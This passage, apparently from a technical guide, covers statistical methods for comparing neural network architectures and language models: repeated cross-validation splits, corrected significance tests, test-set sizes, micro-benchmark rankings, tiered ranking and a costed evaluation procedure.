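sample gain = test items one split would need to match the precision of K splits / test items in each split

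If each split has 60 test items and the sample gain is 8, averaging over the splits is as precise as testing on 480 items. Precision here means only how closely the measured scores match the networks' true accuracy. Eve and colleagues subtracted each network's accuracy on a very large separate dataset from its measured score, so the measure leaves out real differences in quality between trained networks.

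The table compares sample gains on simulated data, with 1,000 training items and a 20% test share, with those the approximation predicts.

| Method | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the approximation | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ridge regression | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 6.8 | 10 |
| Regression on random features | 8.6 | 15 |

The approximation works well for the first two methods, which learn almost the same thing from each training set. Neural networks trained on different splits make different mistakes even on the same test items, so their scores are less correlated and averaging helps more. On real data, the gain from 20 splits reached about 11, and it was between 5.2 and 9.3 for three convolutional networks trained on 400 tissue images.

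Retraining on a fixed split helped much less. With 100 training items, training the small neural network with 20 seeds gave a sample gain of only 2.1. Using 20 different splits instead reduced the standard deviation of the average by a further factor of 1.7.

A researcher can estimate after three to five splits whether more would help. Eve and colleagues calculate the correlation between two networks' errors on the items that both splits tested, then multiply it by the test share. They call the result redundancy. A high value means further splits would mostly repeat the same information. The estimate requires no extra training, but it is unreliable when each split tests fewer than about four items.

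### Testing the difference between two architectures

Comparing architectures on the same splits cancels much of the variation in split difficulty, an effect that the suitability ratio for medical datasets did not account for. But the differences between architectures are still correlated across splits, and an ordinary t-test assumes they are independent.

Suppose architecture A beats architecture B by an average of 0.8 points over 20 paired splits, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The ordinary test gives

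t = 0.8 / (1.5 × √(1/20)) ≈ 2.4

The p-value is about 0.03, which looks significant. Nadeau and Bengio's corrected test adds the ratio of test items to training items, here 20/80 or 0.25:

t = 0.8 / (1.5 × √(1/20 + 0.25)) ≈ 1.0

The p-value is now about 0.34, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.9 to 2.5 points.

The extra 0.25 comes from applying the variance formula, which can also be written as (s² − c)/K + c, to the gaps instead of the scores. The variance across splits of a single dataset estimates s² − c, because chance effects shared by all the splits don't add to it. If c is 0.2s², then s² − c is 0.8s², and c is 0.25 times that.

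With 20 splits, A would need a lead of about 1.7 points to pass the corrected test, and even unlimited splits would only lower that to about 1.5.

Eve and colleagues tried the corrected test on three convolutional networks, using 50 small datasets of each size. They knew the true order from a set of 244,912 images. The table shows how often 20 splits put a pair of networks in the right order, and how often the lead was significant under the test.

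| Better network, worse network | Training images | True gap (points) | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, WideResNet | 640 | 4.0 | 74% | 100% | 26% |
| DenseNet, WideResNet | 240 | 2.5 | 62% | 96% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, DenseNet | 240 | 0.9 | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, DenseNet | 400 | 0.3 | 46% | 70% | 0% |
| DenseNet, MobileNetV2 | 24 | 2.6 | 38% | 56% | 0% |

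Averaging over splits found the right order much more often than the test confirmed it. The test seems somewhat too cautious. When Eve and colleagues compared each network with itself, the test found a false difference in under 3% of cases on average, although its threshold allows 5%. A lead that fails the corrected test may still be the best available guide to which design is better, but it isn't strong evidence.

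Bouthillier and colleagues propose a different rule, based on how often A beats B in paired runs. They call A better if the 95% interval for its win rate starts above 50% and ends above 75%. If A won 14 of 20 splits, the interval would run from 50% to 90%, so A would narrowly fail this test. They calculate that 29 paired runs are enough to detect a true win rate of 75% with a 5% risk of missing it. At a true rate of 60%, the same formula gives about 180 runs.

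The calculation treats the paired runs as independent. This is reasonable for predicting which design would usually win on new splits of the same dataset, but too optimistic for claims about new data from the same source. The corrected test addresses those claims.

### How many test items two trained networks need

The number of test items needed to compare two trained networks depends mainly on how often exactly one of them is right. Items that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. If d is the share of items that only one network gets right and g is the true gap in accuracy, the number of items needed is roughly

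n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/g²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If d is 10% and the gap is one percentage point, only A is right on 5.5% of items and only B is right on 4.5%.

| True gap | d = 10% | d = 15% | d = 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 25,100 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,300 | 2,800 |
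| 5 points | 310 | 470 | 1,000 |

The middle column matches the average disagreement between ImageNet models. The last column is the disagreement expected between two networks with 80% accuracy if their mistakes were independent. Networks that make similar mistakes are therefore easier to compare, if the researcher compares them item by item.

A test set of 200 items, a fifth of a 1,000-item dataset, can reliably reveal only gaps of about six points or more, even when d is 10%. These figures leave out variation between training runs, so a claim about architectures needs more evidence.

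### Rankings from very small test sets

Some developers save time by testing language models on a small selection of questions from a larger benchmark. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used the recorded answers of several hundred models on four benchmarks to test how well such selections preserve rankings. For each selection, they found the smallest accuracy gap between models at which it ranked at least 80% of pairs correctly.

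With ten randomly chosen questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the gap had to be 20 points. tinyBenchmarks, a method that tries to select representative questions, reduced it to 12.5 points. With 500 questions, the gap was two points for both methods. Even the best method for ten questions needed a gap of 3 to 6.5 points, depending on the benchmark. On the three larger benchmarks, random selection was about as good as the other methods once there were around 250 questions.

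Ranking 80% of pairs correctly takes about one-eleventh as many test items as finding a significant difference with 80% power, because (1.96 + 0.84)² in the formula becomes 0.84². If two models are two points apart and exactly one of them is right on 28% of questions, about 500 questions are enough to rank them correctly 80% of the time, which matches the MMLU result. A significance test would need about 5,500 questions to detect the same gap with 80% power.

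Among 32 models with 8 billion weights each, 51% of pairs were at most five points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With 25 questions, no method of selecting the questions could reliably order those pairs. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of two points to order a pair reliably, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

Yauney and colleagues also show why Kendall's tau can be hard to interpret. Ten selected questions gave a tau of 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.43 on another, yet both sets could reliably rank models about six points apart. Model accuracy ranged from 25% to 75% on the first benchmark but only 21% to 45% on the second, so the first probably had more pairs of models that were easy to order.

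### Many architectures and ranking in tiers

Ten architectures make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at a 5% threshold would still produce about two significant differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.11% here. Detecting a one-point gap when d is 10% then requires about 16,800 test items, compared with 7,800 at the 5% threshold. Comparing nine new designs with a single baseline involves only nine tests and requires about 13,000 items.

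Bouthillier and colleagues point out that with hundreds of entrants the correction becomes so strict that the choice of a winner is partly arbitrary. They recommend highlighting every method that hasn't been shown to be worse than the best, as the organisers of the 2018 word-inflection competition did for each language.

This amounts to ranking in tiers. The top tier contains the architecture with the highest average and all those not significantly worse. A researcher can set these aside and form the next tier in the same way. The boundaries are not exact. For example, if A, B and C average 82.0%, 81.2% and 80.4%, and a gap must exceed 1.5 points to be significant, A and B share the top tier and C falls below it, even though the gap between B and C is not significant.

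Designs in the same tier may still differ in quality. With little data, an experiment may be too weak to detect even large differences, so it is useful to report the averages and their intervals alongside the tiers.

### How many datasets

Showing that one architecture is generally better requires several datasets, and the sample size is then the number of datasets. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers typically use three to five. With so few, the usual test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Even if architecture A beats architecture B on all five datasets, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or about 0.06. Six wins out of six would give about 0.03.

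An alternative is to test each dataset separately, correct for the number of tests, and accept a new method only if it improves on every dataset. This can work with a few datasets, but the correction becomes severe with many.

Ranking similar methods can take far more datasets. Klüttermann et al. repeatedly ranked seven anomaly detection algorithms and found that, with about 200 datasets, the standard deviation of an algorithm's rank averaged roughly 0.2 places. Additional datasets helped less and less because the choice of hyperparameters still changed the ranking. Training seeds had a negligible effect. Most of the algorithms were simple classical methods, so 200 is not a rule for neural networks. Still, the result suggests using computing time for more datasets before more seeds.

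### Training sizes at which one run is misleading

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, found that in regression, where a network predicts a number, scores do not always become steadily more consistent as the training set grows. They trained the same small architecture in several ways on between 10 and 2,000 items. Each of the 50 runs at each size used new training items and new initial weights.

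One version of the network learned to predict both a value and its uncertainty. Its scores became much less consistent at certain training sizes. The table shows how far one run's score typically was from the 50-run average at the worst training size for each dataset.

| Dataset | Training items | Typical error of one run | Runs within 10% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm movements | 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% |
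| Bicycle rentals in Seoul | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Electricity use in Tetouan | 20 | 77.3% | About 0% |

To reduce the typical error to 10%, a researcher would need to average about 17 runs on the robot data and 88 on the bicycle data.

The problem seems to come mostly from the training recipe. A version that estimated its uncertainty with dropout stayed below 10% error on the robot data and below 20% on the other two datasets. Changing how the first version weighted its errors during training largely removed the peaks. Zhan and colleagues found no such peaks in four classification datasets. Even so, a number of runs that is enough at one training size may be too few at another, so the spread is worth checking at each size.

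### Giving close contenders more runs

Giving every architecture the same number of runs wastes time on designs that are clearly behind. Moss and colleagues suggest sequential halving, which runs all the candidates a few times, drops the worse half and repeats. With four candidates and a budget of 16 runs, each candidate gets two runs, and the best two then get four more each. Those two finish with six runs each, instead of the four they would get if the runs were shared equally.

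Another method keeps running the most promising candidates until the estimated probability that one of them is best reaches a chosen level, such as 99%. It treats scores from different splits as independent, so the stated confidence is too high for a claim about new data when all the splits come from one small dataset.

### A procedure and its costs

The following steps start with the checks that need the fewest resources. The amounts given are for a hypothetical comparison of eight architectures on 1,000 items, with 50 tuning trials per architecture.

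1. Decide the smallest gap that would matter and check whether the dataset could reveal it. With 1,000 items, gaps below about three points will usually be too small to confirm, even if cross-validation tests every item. This step needs no training.
2. Tune every architecture equally, with the same number of trials. This takes 400 training runs.
3. Run five-fold cross-validation with the same splits for every architecture and new seeds for the weights and data order in each run. Keep the proportions of the classes equal across splits, which costs nothing. This takes 40 runs.
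4. Check for failed runs, drop the architectures that are clearly behind, and repeat the cross-validation three more times for the rest. If three architectures remain, this takes 45 runs.
5. Apply the corrected test and report the ranking in tiers. The correction for multiple comparisons should count all 28 original pairs, because the early results decided which three remained. This step needs no training.
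6. To support a broader claim, repeat the comparison on other datasets and training sizes, or on a shifted test set that resembles the intended use. With new tuning, each repetition costs about as much as the first.

Steps 1 to 5 take 485 runs, or about 81 hours at ten minutes each. Tuning accounts for 400 of those runs. Testing each architecture on just one split would still take 408, so the additional splits increase the total by only 19%. The steps reuse one set of tuned settings, so some items that influenced the tuning later serve as test items. Repeating the search inside every training set would avoid this, but it would take 8,160 runs, or 1,360 hours, for all eight architectures on 20 splits.
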